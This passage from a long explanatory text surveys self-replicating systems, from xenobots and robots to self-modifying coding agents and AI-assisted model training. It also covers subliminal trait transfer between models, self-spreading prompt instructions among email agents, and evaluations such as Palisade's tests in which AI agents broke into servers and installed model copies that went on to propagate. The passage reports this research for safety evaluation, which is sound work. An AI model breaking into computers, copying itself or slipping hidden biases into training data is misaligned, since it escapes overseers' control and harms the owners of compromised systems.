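Living cells offer a different way around the problem of parts, because a cell can grow its own machinery. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used frog cells to build xenobots, named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. A computer evolved designs made of two kinds of simulated block, one that contracts like heart muscle and one that is passive like skin. It ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept designs that still moved when the muscle contracted irregularly. The researchers then sculpted frog tissue by hand to approximate a chosen design.

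In simulation, some early xenobot designs bounded along and spent nearly half of each stride in the air. Real tissue could not do this, so the researchers changed the simulation. Six xenobots built to a later design moved in the predicted direction. They travelled much less far when turned upside down, as the simulation had also predicted, which showed that their shape affected how they moved. The xenobots lived for days or weeks without food, but they did not reproduce.

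The xenobots that did reproduce swim by beating *cilia*, tiny hairs on their surface. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) placed 12 of them, each a sphere of about 3,000 cells, in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they happened to push loose cells into piles, where the cells stuck together. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new spheres with cilia. The researchers moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, and the process could begin again. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, at any cell concentration the researchers tried.

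Replication stopped after one generation of offspring in four of five trials, while the fifth trial reached a second generation. The offspring were smaller and fewer with each generation, until the piles were too small to become swimmers.

The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better shape of parent. It tested nine copies of each shape in a simulated dish and scored the group by

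*f* = *s*/*p* + *g*

where *g* is the number of generations produced, *s* is the size of the largest pile at the end, and *p* is the size a pile needs to develop, which they set at 108 blocks. If a group had offspring, and the best pile those offspring built had 54 blocks, the group scored 1.5. The fraction told the algorithm which failures had come closest to succeeding. In one run, the most successful line began with a sphere whose best pile reached 74 per cent of the necessary size. Its descendants were first rings and then C-shapes, and the C-shapes had grandchildren.

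A C-shaped body can catch loose cells in its opening and push them along together. When the researchers built C-shaped parents out of frog tissue, three trials reached two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The average was 3 generations, compared with 1.2 for spherical parents. Eight trials in total are modest evidence, but the C-shapes did better even though the most successful sphere trial had a denser supply of cells than any C-shape trial.

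However, the algorithm changed only the first parents. C-shaped parents had spherical offspring, as spherical parents did, but larger ones. Across all eight trials, the size of the first generation correlated strongly with the number of generations that followed. The C-shape therefore gave the line a head start without giving the descendants a better way to reproduce.

Publicity made the result sound more open-ended. In a University of Vermont press release, *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, Brown wrote that new xenobots could go out and build copies of themselves "again and again", but the release also quotes Sam Kriegman saying that it is very hard to keep the system reproducing. Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, told the biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS that the new shapes reached "four or five successive generations". The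 published trials reached at most four generations, in one dish.

### Do xenobots really reproduce?

A sceptic can object that xenobots do not reproduce, because their offspring are not made from them and somebody else supplied the cells. Blackiston agrees that the offspring are not made from their parents. In Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves*, he compares the xenobots to robots that find loose parts and put them together.

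Building offspring from loose parts does not by itself rule out reproduction. Von Neumann's machine also contributes none of its own body to its offspring, and if it worked, nobody would deny that it had reproduced. Every other robot in this section that copies itself does so the same way. Needing a supply of parts does not settle the matter either, since every replicator has a host environment.

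The objection is stronger when it concerns how much the parent contributes. Cells from this part of a frog embryo stick together and grow cilia without instruction once they touch. Biologists have known this for decades, and some told the team that its simplest xenobots were only familiar embryonic tissue. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), Blackiston largely agrees about these spherical xenobots. He adds that he does not consider any of the designs organisms, and calls their self-replication "a fragile process" that depends on careful adjustment by the investigator. Michael Levin writes in the same essay that people make the first xenobots the same way xenobots make the next ones, by gathering cells and letting them do the rest. A researcher could therefore do the parent's job by hand, but the trials without parents show that the cells do need to be gathered.

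Besides supplying cells, people moved the offspring to new dishes and, in later rounds, chose the 12 largest to be parents.

Xenobot replication is weakest on heredity. Joshua Bongard, another of the team, argues that a xenobot has no separate machine and description, because its geometry determines how it moves and therefore whether it replicates; in his words, "the shape is the tape". If so, the parent does not copy its tape, because C-shaped parents produce spherical offspring. Every cell contains the frog genome, but the loose cells had it before the parent touched them. The main trait passed between generations is size, which shrinks. Kriegman and colleagues themselves say that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint.

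If self-replication means causing a working copy to form that can then do the same, four of the five sphere trials fail, because the offspring had no offspring of their own. The other trials meet the definition for a few rounds. Calling this reproduction is reasonable as long as the term isn't taken to imply an ability to evolve.

Kriegman and colleagues also simulated xenobots that do useful work as they reproduce, pushing wires together to complete electrical circuits. After 50 rounds of dividing the offspring between new dishes, the simulated xenobots had switched on 5,024 lights, and the total grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds. But each new dish came with fresh cells and electronic parts. The researchers say such growth needs a supply of cells that also grows faster than linearly. They suggest that frogs could provide it, since one female can produce thousands of eggs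 a day, though the frogs would then be doing most of the reproduction. Kriegman wrote in *Biological Robots* that real xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet.

### Human cells and written genomes

Later *biobots* (moving structures made of cells) have advanced more in building themselves than in reproducing. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced "anthrobots", which grow from adult human airway cells. Each begins as a single cell that divides until it forms a small swimming cluster, so nobody has to sculpt it. An anthrobot builds far more of its own body than a xenobot's offspring does, but it does not reproduce.

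AI has also written descriptions for things that reproduce very well. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on DNA had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. In von Neumann's terms, the AI wrote G, the description, and the infected bacterium supplied the constructor and the copier. Unlike a xenobot, such a virus passes its description to its offspring, including any mutations, so it can evolve. It cannot make its parts without a cell, and the AI that wrote its genome did not reproduce.

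### From modules to raw material

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | What the parent did | What came ready-made | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Tipped neighbours so that they hooked together | Shaped blocks | Joined the first pair and shook the row |
| LEGO robot | Found and joined four subsystems | Subsystems and the program | Built the subsystems and laid guide lines |
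| Cornell cubes | Stacked cubes into a second tower | Cubes with motors and the program; electricity | Restocked the feeding points |
| RepRap | Printed plastic parts | Motors, electronics, metal rods, plastic | Assembled the printer |
| Mother robot | Designed, glued and tested children that cannot build | Cubes with motors, batteries and computers | Supplied the cubes |
| Truss Links | Lifted a triangle and star so that they could close | Complete links with charged batteries | Steered the links |
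| Xenobots | Pushed cells into piles | Living cells | Supplied cells, moved offspring, chose the largest |
| Lunar factory (design only) | Would mine, refine, cast and assemble | Chips and other "vitamins" | Would ship the vitamins from Earth |

No machine built so far has made its own motors or chips. Xenobots' offspring do grow motors, in the form of cilia, but the supplied cells grow them, not the parent. *Self-Concern Across Scales* notes that existing self-replicating robots still depend on supplied materials they cannot make.

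Ending that dependence would take more than adding a few machines to the robot. An electric motor needs insulated copper wire, magnets and bearings. A robot that is to make its own wire needs a machine for drawing it, and that machine has dies, rollers and a motor, which the robot must then make as well. Suppose a robot has *m* kinds of part that it cannot make, and that the equipment for making each one introduces, on average, *r* further kinds that it cannot make. The total number of kinds it must learn to make is

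*m*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *m*/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. With 40 missing kinds and *r* at 0.5, the total is 80. At 0.9 it is 400, and at 1 or above the list never ends. This is only a sketch, since real parts vary enormously in difficulty, but it explains why the last few per cent of closure can cost more than all the rest. It also suggests what engineers should aim for, which is equipment that can make many kinds of part, including its own.

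Cells already have such equipment. As Wyder and colleagues observe, living things build their proteins from only about 20 amino acids. The same machinery assembles nearly all of these proteins, including its own, so a cell seldom needs new machinery to make a new kind of protein. Robotics has nothing comparable. The materials in one Truss Link cost more than $200 and are mostly off-the-shelf components from separate industries. Wyder and colleagues plan to make the modules smaller and simpler, and eventually to build single robots from millions of them. Even those robots could grow only where someone had supplied modules.

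Chips are probably the hardest part for a self-replicating machine to make for itself, because making them takes extremely pure materials and some of the most precise machinery in existence. The AI agent on the rented computer needs chips too, but people have already built vast numbers of computers that can run it, while there is no comparable supply of loose Truss Links.

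## AI systems that build, train and alter other AI systems

An AI agent that builds another agent has an easier task than a robot that builds a robot, because it can use computers that people have already made. The new agent consists of weights and a harness, and both are files. An agent can rewrite a harness and help people train new weights. It can also change an existing agent through the data that agent learns from or the messages it reads.

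### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected success. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version was out of reach until capable language-model agents appeared. The obstacle is proving that a change will help. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful for a programming agent, but nobody can prove that it won't cause the language model using it to make mistakes.

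*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one programming agent, made of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats the following loop.

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high test scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
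2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, and the altered version is the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the changes were simple, such as letting later agents view part of a file instead of the whole, or make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

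The scores used for selection are probably slightly too high, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, compared with 30.7 per cent on the full set. But the improvement held when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

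Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement mattered by having the original agent make every modification. Progress soon tapered off. In another test, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad change held back the agents that came after it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always built on the highest-scoring agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

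These agents reproduce with inherited variation, and their scores affect how many children they have, so the archive meets the requirements for Darwinian evolution. The process is closer to breeding than to Tierra, because a separate program chooses the parents and no agent ever replaces another. Only the harness evolves, because the agents cannot change the language model they run on or the selection program. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests miss something important, such as safety, the loop could make a fault worse with each generation. They ran the agents in isolation and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

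Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* adds the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

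There is also evidence that such loops achieve less than their scores suggest. Xie cites a 2026 comparison in which automatically improving harnesses did not consistently beat using more computing on each problem, when both had the same budget. In an earlier system called STOP, a program that improved other programs also worked on its own code. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. An agent has to be fairly good at programming before its changes to itself do more good than harm.

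### A language model inside von Neumann's machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software outside the agents starts the children and selects which ones to keep. Xie's *Dalek*, a single-author preprint of September 2026, puts more of this work inside the system that reproduces. It starts from von Neumann's machine, E = (A + B + C + D) + G, in which the payload D played no part in reproduction. Xie makes D a language model, which writes new components, and a "compiler", which tests them.

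The description, G, is a text containing the source code of every component, including the constructor and the program that carries messages between components. Each machine also keeps a ledger of the messages it has handled and the components it has installed. An offspring inherits G but starts with an empty ledger. Two machines with identical descriptions are therefore still different individuals, whereas von Neumann's design left open whether they would be.

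In the simplest experiment, Xie asked a machine to write "hello" in a file and read it back. The machine had no component for handling files, so the language model wrote one. The compiler rejected the first two drafts and accepted the third. The constructor installed the component and added it to G, and the machine used it to finish the task. The process took about 90 seconds. When the machine later reproduced, its offspring had an exact copy of the component but not the file containing "hello".

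Dalek's offspring inherit whatever abilities their parent wrote into the description. Animals don't inherit learned skills this way. A blacksmith's children have to learn the trade because his skill does not enter his genome. Von Neumann imagined changes to G as accidents that descendants would survive or not, but here the machine tests a change before passing it on.

In another experiment, Xie removed C, the controller, and the machine's next attempt to reproduce failed. The language model then received a specification of what C must do, without the old code, and wrote a 2,112-character replacement that differed from the original. With this replacement, the machine produced an offspring, which inherited the new controller and used it to produce a grandchild.

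The ledgers record a single run of each experiment that used a live language model, which is enough to show that the sequence can happen but not how often it would succeed. Two of the five experiments used a scripted stand-in for the model. One of these tested recovery from crashes, and the other showed that descendants could inherit a changed version of the message-carrying program. In the third live-model experiment, one machine restarted a neighbour that had stopped. Its first attempts failed because of a mistake in one command, which the machine corrected only after someone outside had found it.

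The host computer runs the programs, stores the files and sends the messages. More importantly, the language model is a remote service. G contains the program that contacts the model but not the model's weights, so offspring do not inherit the machine's most capable part. If the provider shut the service down, every descendant could still copy itself, but none could write a new component until somebody connected another model. People also supplied the tasks, the specification and the requests to reproduce. Xie acknowledges this, and claims only that the machine can incorporate changes into itself and pass them to its descendants.

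### Helping to train the next model

Neither system produces new weights for a large language model, which is much more expensive, but AI has helped with parts of that job. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which its Gemini language models propose changes to a program, software scores the results, and the models work from the best versions. One target was code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made this code 23 per cent faster and shortened the training by 1 per cent.

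The difference between those figures is easy to explain. If a piece of code takes up a fraction *p* of a job and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The 23 per cent speed-up saved 1 per cent of the total training time, so the code must have taken up only about 5 per cent of that time. Even reducing the code's running time to zero would have saved no more than about 5 per cent.

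AlphaEvolve helped train its successors but did not reproduce. Hintze distinguishes his replicators from systems like AlphaEvolve because in those systems the language model supplies the mutations and something else evolves.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its production software in May 2026, according to company figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent in February 2025. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months.

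Claude's share of the code does not measure its share of the research. If the first two figures describe the same engineers, someone who used to add 100 lines now adds 800, of which Claude writes at least 640. That leaves up to 160 lines for the engineer, so Claude's share could have reached 80 per cent without people writing any less. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do, or whether eight times as much code was eight times as valuable.

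The formula for AlphaEvolve also applies to researchers' time. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5, times faster. Researchers spend the rest of the time choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. If AI speeds up those parts too, the overall speedup could be much larger.

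Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This skill matters for building AI, but the test has a clear target and an automatic measure of success, like the tasks given to AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and much research has neither.

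All these numbers come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited them and that the company had filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Anthropic had an interest in making its product look powerful, though in the same report it argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing development. It uses *recursive self-improvement* to mean that a model develops its own successor with very little human work. It presented this as a possible result of the trend, so even by its own account the 80 per cent figure does not describe a model that reproduces.

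### Passing on a trait through numbers

People often train one model, the *student*, on text produced by another, the *teacher*. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait that the text never mentions. They called this *subliminal learning*.

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, or another animal.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
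3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without telling it to love anything.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a model that did not train on the owl-lover's numbers.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation for cases where the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes this explanation.

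A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates the idea. Its answer to a number question is *u* + *v*, and its preference for owls is *u*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *u* by 1, and so also raises its number by 1. The student starts with the original weights and is trained only to match the teacher's number. The standard training method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights have the same effect, so each rises by 0.5. The student's number now matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls has risen by 0.5.

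For larger models, let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's weights, and *J* the table showing how much each weight affects each answer. If the changes are small and the student minimizes squared error, its first training step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is proportional to

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which cannot be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the training questions are about. It can still move away on a particular trait. If the liking for owls in the toy model were *u* − 2*v*, the teacher's would rise by 1 and the student's would fall by 0.5. And a student whose liking for owls depends on some third weight would learn the numbers without any change in its view of owls.

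### How strong the effect is, and when it appears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. In their clearest example for the default settings, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. (The count was automatic, so a "wolverine" was also a wolf.)

The researchers concluded that the effect comes from *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers, but a LoRA addition of rank 8 has only 8 × (4,000 + 4,000), or 64,000. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and mostly disappeared at very low and very high ranks. It disappeared completely when they trained all the weights.

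The effect also depended heavily on a sentence at the start of each conversation that identifies the model. When that sentence used the name "ChatGPT" in both training and testing, up to 97.9 per cent of answers contained "wolf". When the same student models were tested with the name "Qwen" instead, the figure was never above 1.0 per cent. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning fragile. The result is also a problem for anyone testing a model, because a trait that appears in almost every answer with one opening sentence can be undetectable with another.

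Two other studies found transfer without the LoRA shortcut. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also found the original method unreliable, since it worked in only one of the four models they tried. They then gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity while it wrote. This transferred preferences in all four models, even when they trained all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues used the original approach of training students on the teacher's numbers, and found transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models.

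Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the two models must share a starting point. They trained thousands of student models and counted a transfer as successful only if the student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every student in the comparison group.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median increase among those students |
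|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger for number lists, as the mathematics suggests, but some of the effect remains without one. The fourth row shows more than eight times as many successes as chance would normally produce, though most of those increases were tiny. The largest increases in Pythia often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

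Sharing a starting point mattered less in another form of training, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher shows it how probable every possible next word was. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs with the same starting point had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher gives probabilities for animal names even when the text contains none. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most probable words at each point, leaving out 43 animal words greatly reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model. AI developers increasingly use this form of training, so it may matter more in practice than training on lists of numbers.

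Some models are better at teaching preferences to other models than at learning them, while others are better at learning. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of its original training. They could predict most of the differences in transfer by multiplying two scores, one for how well a version passes on a preference and one for how well it picks one up. A test in which a model teaches a copy of itself can therefore miss a model that teaches well but learns poorly.

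Removing suspicious words from training data does not reliably prevent this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often each number came first. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference, and students from OLMo, another family of research models, acquired 5 to 36 per cent. Morgulis and Hewitt found a more promising check. By training a single vector (a list of numbers) on the suspect data, they could largely reconstruct the vector that had biased the teacher, and a model given the reconstruction could describe the bias in words.

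Most of these experiments concern a model's favourite animal, a harmless trait that is easy to measure. Morgulis and Hewitt also made student models more likely to produce false or harmful statements, such as that Barack Obama runs Apple, though such statements remained unlikely. They cite other work in which general misbehaviour passed from teacher to student, but the effects were modest. These results don't show that a complicated goal could pass through a list of numbers as easily as a preference for wolves.

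### Instructions that spread between agents

An agent can also change another agent without training it, by sending it a message. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi tested whether an instruction could spread between AI assistants that read and answer email. They measured how often an assistant that had processed a message containing the instruction both followed it and copied it into its own messages. In their test system, the instruction could spread from one assistant to the next without human action.

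In the same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs, and gave one of them a manipulated image. The image's effect spread exponentially until almost every agent showed it. If each affected agent meets one other per round, the number affected can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds, which is few for software.

Both experiments measured what can happen when agents pass material along automatically and nothing filters it, not how often this happens in ordinary use. Many agents exchanged messages in an incident in July 2026, but a message that an agent chooses to write is different from an instruction that makes each reader repeat it.

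Such an instruction keeps spreading only if each affected agent goes on to affect more than one other on average. If an agent normally sends messages to ten others and each has a 20 per cent chance of being affected, the average is two and the instruction spreads. A filter that stops three-quarters of the messages reduces the average to 0.5, and the instruction dies out. An imperfect defence can therefore stop the spread, at least until somebody finds an instruction that gets past it.

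### Inheritance, teaching or infection?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Dalek are closer to inheritance than subliminal learning is, because each new agent starts with its parent's code. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a related teacher model, which resembles inheritance, but the student already exists and can acquire traits from several teachers in turn. The teacher's trait may also be temporary, such as a love of owls that lasts only while the teacher is under an instruction to love them.

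"Teaching" is the usual word for training one model on another's output, and it fits when the student learns what the text is about, as when Hintze's small Qwen child learned some of its parent's general knowledge. The word fits subliminal learning badly. A pupil who copies out a teacher's sums does not normally come to share the teacher's favourite animal, but in subliminal learning a student model can pick up that kind of trait from text that shows no sign of it.

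Self-spreading instructions are best compared to an infection, because an affected agent passes the instructions on to others. The instructions usually sit in the agent's messages or memory and do not change its weights, so deleting the text can remove their effect completely. A preference acquired through training is much harder to remove, but it does not spread by itself. A student model that prefers wolves has no tendency to train other models, so it passes on the preference only if someone uses its output as training data.

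The two channels could combine. An instruction might cause agents to produce text with a hidden bias, and a company might later train a new model on that text. None of the experiments here tested this.

### Who is the parent?

An animal's parents supply its genome and some of the machinery that starts its development, and they pass on their own traits. With AI, different parties can do these things. In Hintze's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome and the software that ran it, but the small model trained from that genome wrote the next genome.

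One test of descent is whether changing the supposed parent changes the offspring in the same way, and whether the offspring can pass the change on. Opus 5.5 fails this test because the small model would have been the same if another author had written the same 1,791 bytes. Opus 5.5 was a designer, as von Neumann was. The small model was a parent, because a mistake in its version of the genome appeared in its offspring and in their offspring.

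By the same test, the parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is the agent whose code the children inherit. The language model that every generation uses is part of the host environment. In Dalek, the parent is the machine that supplied the description, although a remote model wrote some of it. In subliminal learning, a student model gets nearly everything from the model whose weights it started with, and one preference from its teacher. Similarly, a bacterium inherits its genome from the cell that divided and may later pick up a gene from a neighbour.

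A new commercial model has no single parent by this test. Engineers choose its design, an older model may write much of the code and some of the training text, and the company's training software produces the weights. The older model is partly a parent if the new model picks up its quirks from that text, but its role in writing the code is more like an engineer's. The training software is not a parent, even though it can put the same fault into every model it makes, as a factory can.

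Asking where a particular trait came from is more useful, but it requires good records, which even researchers can get wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models had the same starting weights, although they were supposed to have different ones. They had to train two new models to test whether sharing starting weights mattered.

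## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers

The agent on the rented computer found a password, copied its files to a second machine and ran them there. Researchers have tested real agents on parts of this job since 2023, usually supplying the other parts themselves. A success rate therefore means little unless we know which parts the agent had to do. The whole job has five requirements.

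1. *Obtain computing power.* The agent needs the use of another computer with enough memory to run the model. It might pay for one, receive access or break in.
2. *Obtain the weights.* An agent whose weights are on its own disk can simply copy them. Claude runs on servers that its users do not control, so an agent built on Claude would first have to steal the weights.
3. *Start a working copy.* The agent has to install the supporting software, load the weights, add the harness and check that the new model answers.
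4. *Keep the copy running.* The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and administrators who notice it.
5. *Have the copy repeat the process.* Without this, the agent has made a copy but has not replicated itself in the full sense, because the copy cannot do the same.

An agent can be fairly good at every step and still rarely finish. If it met each of the five requirements 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵).

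### The first tests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran an early test in 2023. It gave simple agents twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

A year later, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line". According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they told two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, to copy themselves. Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Qwen in nine of ten. The models planned the work themselves, and when other programs got in the way, they shut them down or restarted the computer.

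But Pan and colleagues had supplied both the computing power and the weights. The agents already controlled a computer with a working installation of the model on its disk, and they had to duplicate that installation elsewhere on the same machine. Ten trials are also too few for a precise estimate, since a model that succeeds in five of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The group later tested 32 systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including some with models of only 14 billion weights.

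The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead tested the component skills of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench, published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on a computer, and staying there. One task, called Recursive Replication, tests whether an agent can put copies of itself on a network of machines and whether a copy can then do the same. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating websites that rent it out, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. The institute also cautioned that success on every component would not guarantee successful self-replication.

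Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, by a measure that counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which reaches 50 per cent when *p* is only 6.7 per cent. The measure suits an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but flatters one that would lose its access after the first failure.

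Scores have risen quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites later AISI figures showing that measured capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. These figures are still for separate tasks.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the steps in one experiment. They put an agent on one computer and a deliberately vulnerable web server on another, which had processors powerful enough to run a large language model. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and install a working copy of a model and its harness, but the agent had to find the vulnerability itself. A run counted as a success if the new model answered a question, so the copy did not have to stay running or copy itself again.

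The results for three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus show what made the task difficult. The counts exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model and release date | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | New model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

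All three versions broke in almost every time, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent, between models released nine months apart, came from moving the weights and getting the software to work. This is good evidence that Claude became better at setting up a language model on an unfamiliar machine. The test can't show whether Claude also became better at breaking into computers, because this target was too easy. The samples are small, but the margins of error (roughly 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 for Opus 4.6) are far apart.

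OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. It refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15 per cent. Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 and succeeded in 72 per cent of all runs. The rates that exclude refusals come closer to measuring what the models can do, because refusals depend partly on how a request is worded, and a determined person could reword it.

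Models with downloadable weights did about as well as GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and runs on one data-centre processor, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47. In these runs, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, and many runs failed at this handover. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers that ran out of time or agents that reached the limit on how much text they can work with. A better harness might prevent both, but nobody has tested how much it would help.

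### Whose copy was it?

The Claude and GPT agents were tested on copying another company's model rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server and installed the model 81 per cent of the time.

Claude was not the parent by the test of descent used for trained models, because replacing it with a different agent would not have changed the offspring, as long as the installation worked. Its role was similar to that of Samuel Butler's bumblebee, which carried pollen for the clover. The result still matters because clover spreads very well with the help of bees, and a capable closed model could likewise distribute an open one that would spread less well on its own.

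In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own computer, though nobody had suggested this. A replicator that does this needs to carry less data, but the website becomes part of its host environment, and the website's owners can remove the weights.

The Qwen agents did copy their own weights, so they come closer to reproduction. To see whether the copies could reproduce in turn, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, started it as the new attacker and gave it a different target. It succeeded in 9 per cent of runs, and copies from the next round succeeded in 6 per cent. With 19 per cent for the first round, this gives

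0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one chance in a thousand that a chain would reach three copies if each agent had one attempt and did not refuse.

Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain. Air and colleagues started it on a computer in Canada with one prompt, and it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. Each copy received the original prompt and launched the next attack without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. One success can't establish how often such chains would form, but if every step had the 33 per cent success rate of this model's first-round runs, about one chain in 27 would produce three copies.

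The researchers also rented all four computers, made sure that each could run the model, and arranged for every copy to find the next target under the same name. Each target had a different weakness, which the copy had to find, but no copy had to look for a suitable computer. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main obstacle on the open internet, because few servers have the right processors and even fewer are also reachable and poorly protected.

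### A week on an isolated network

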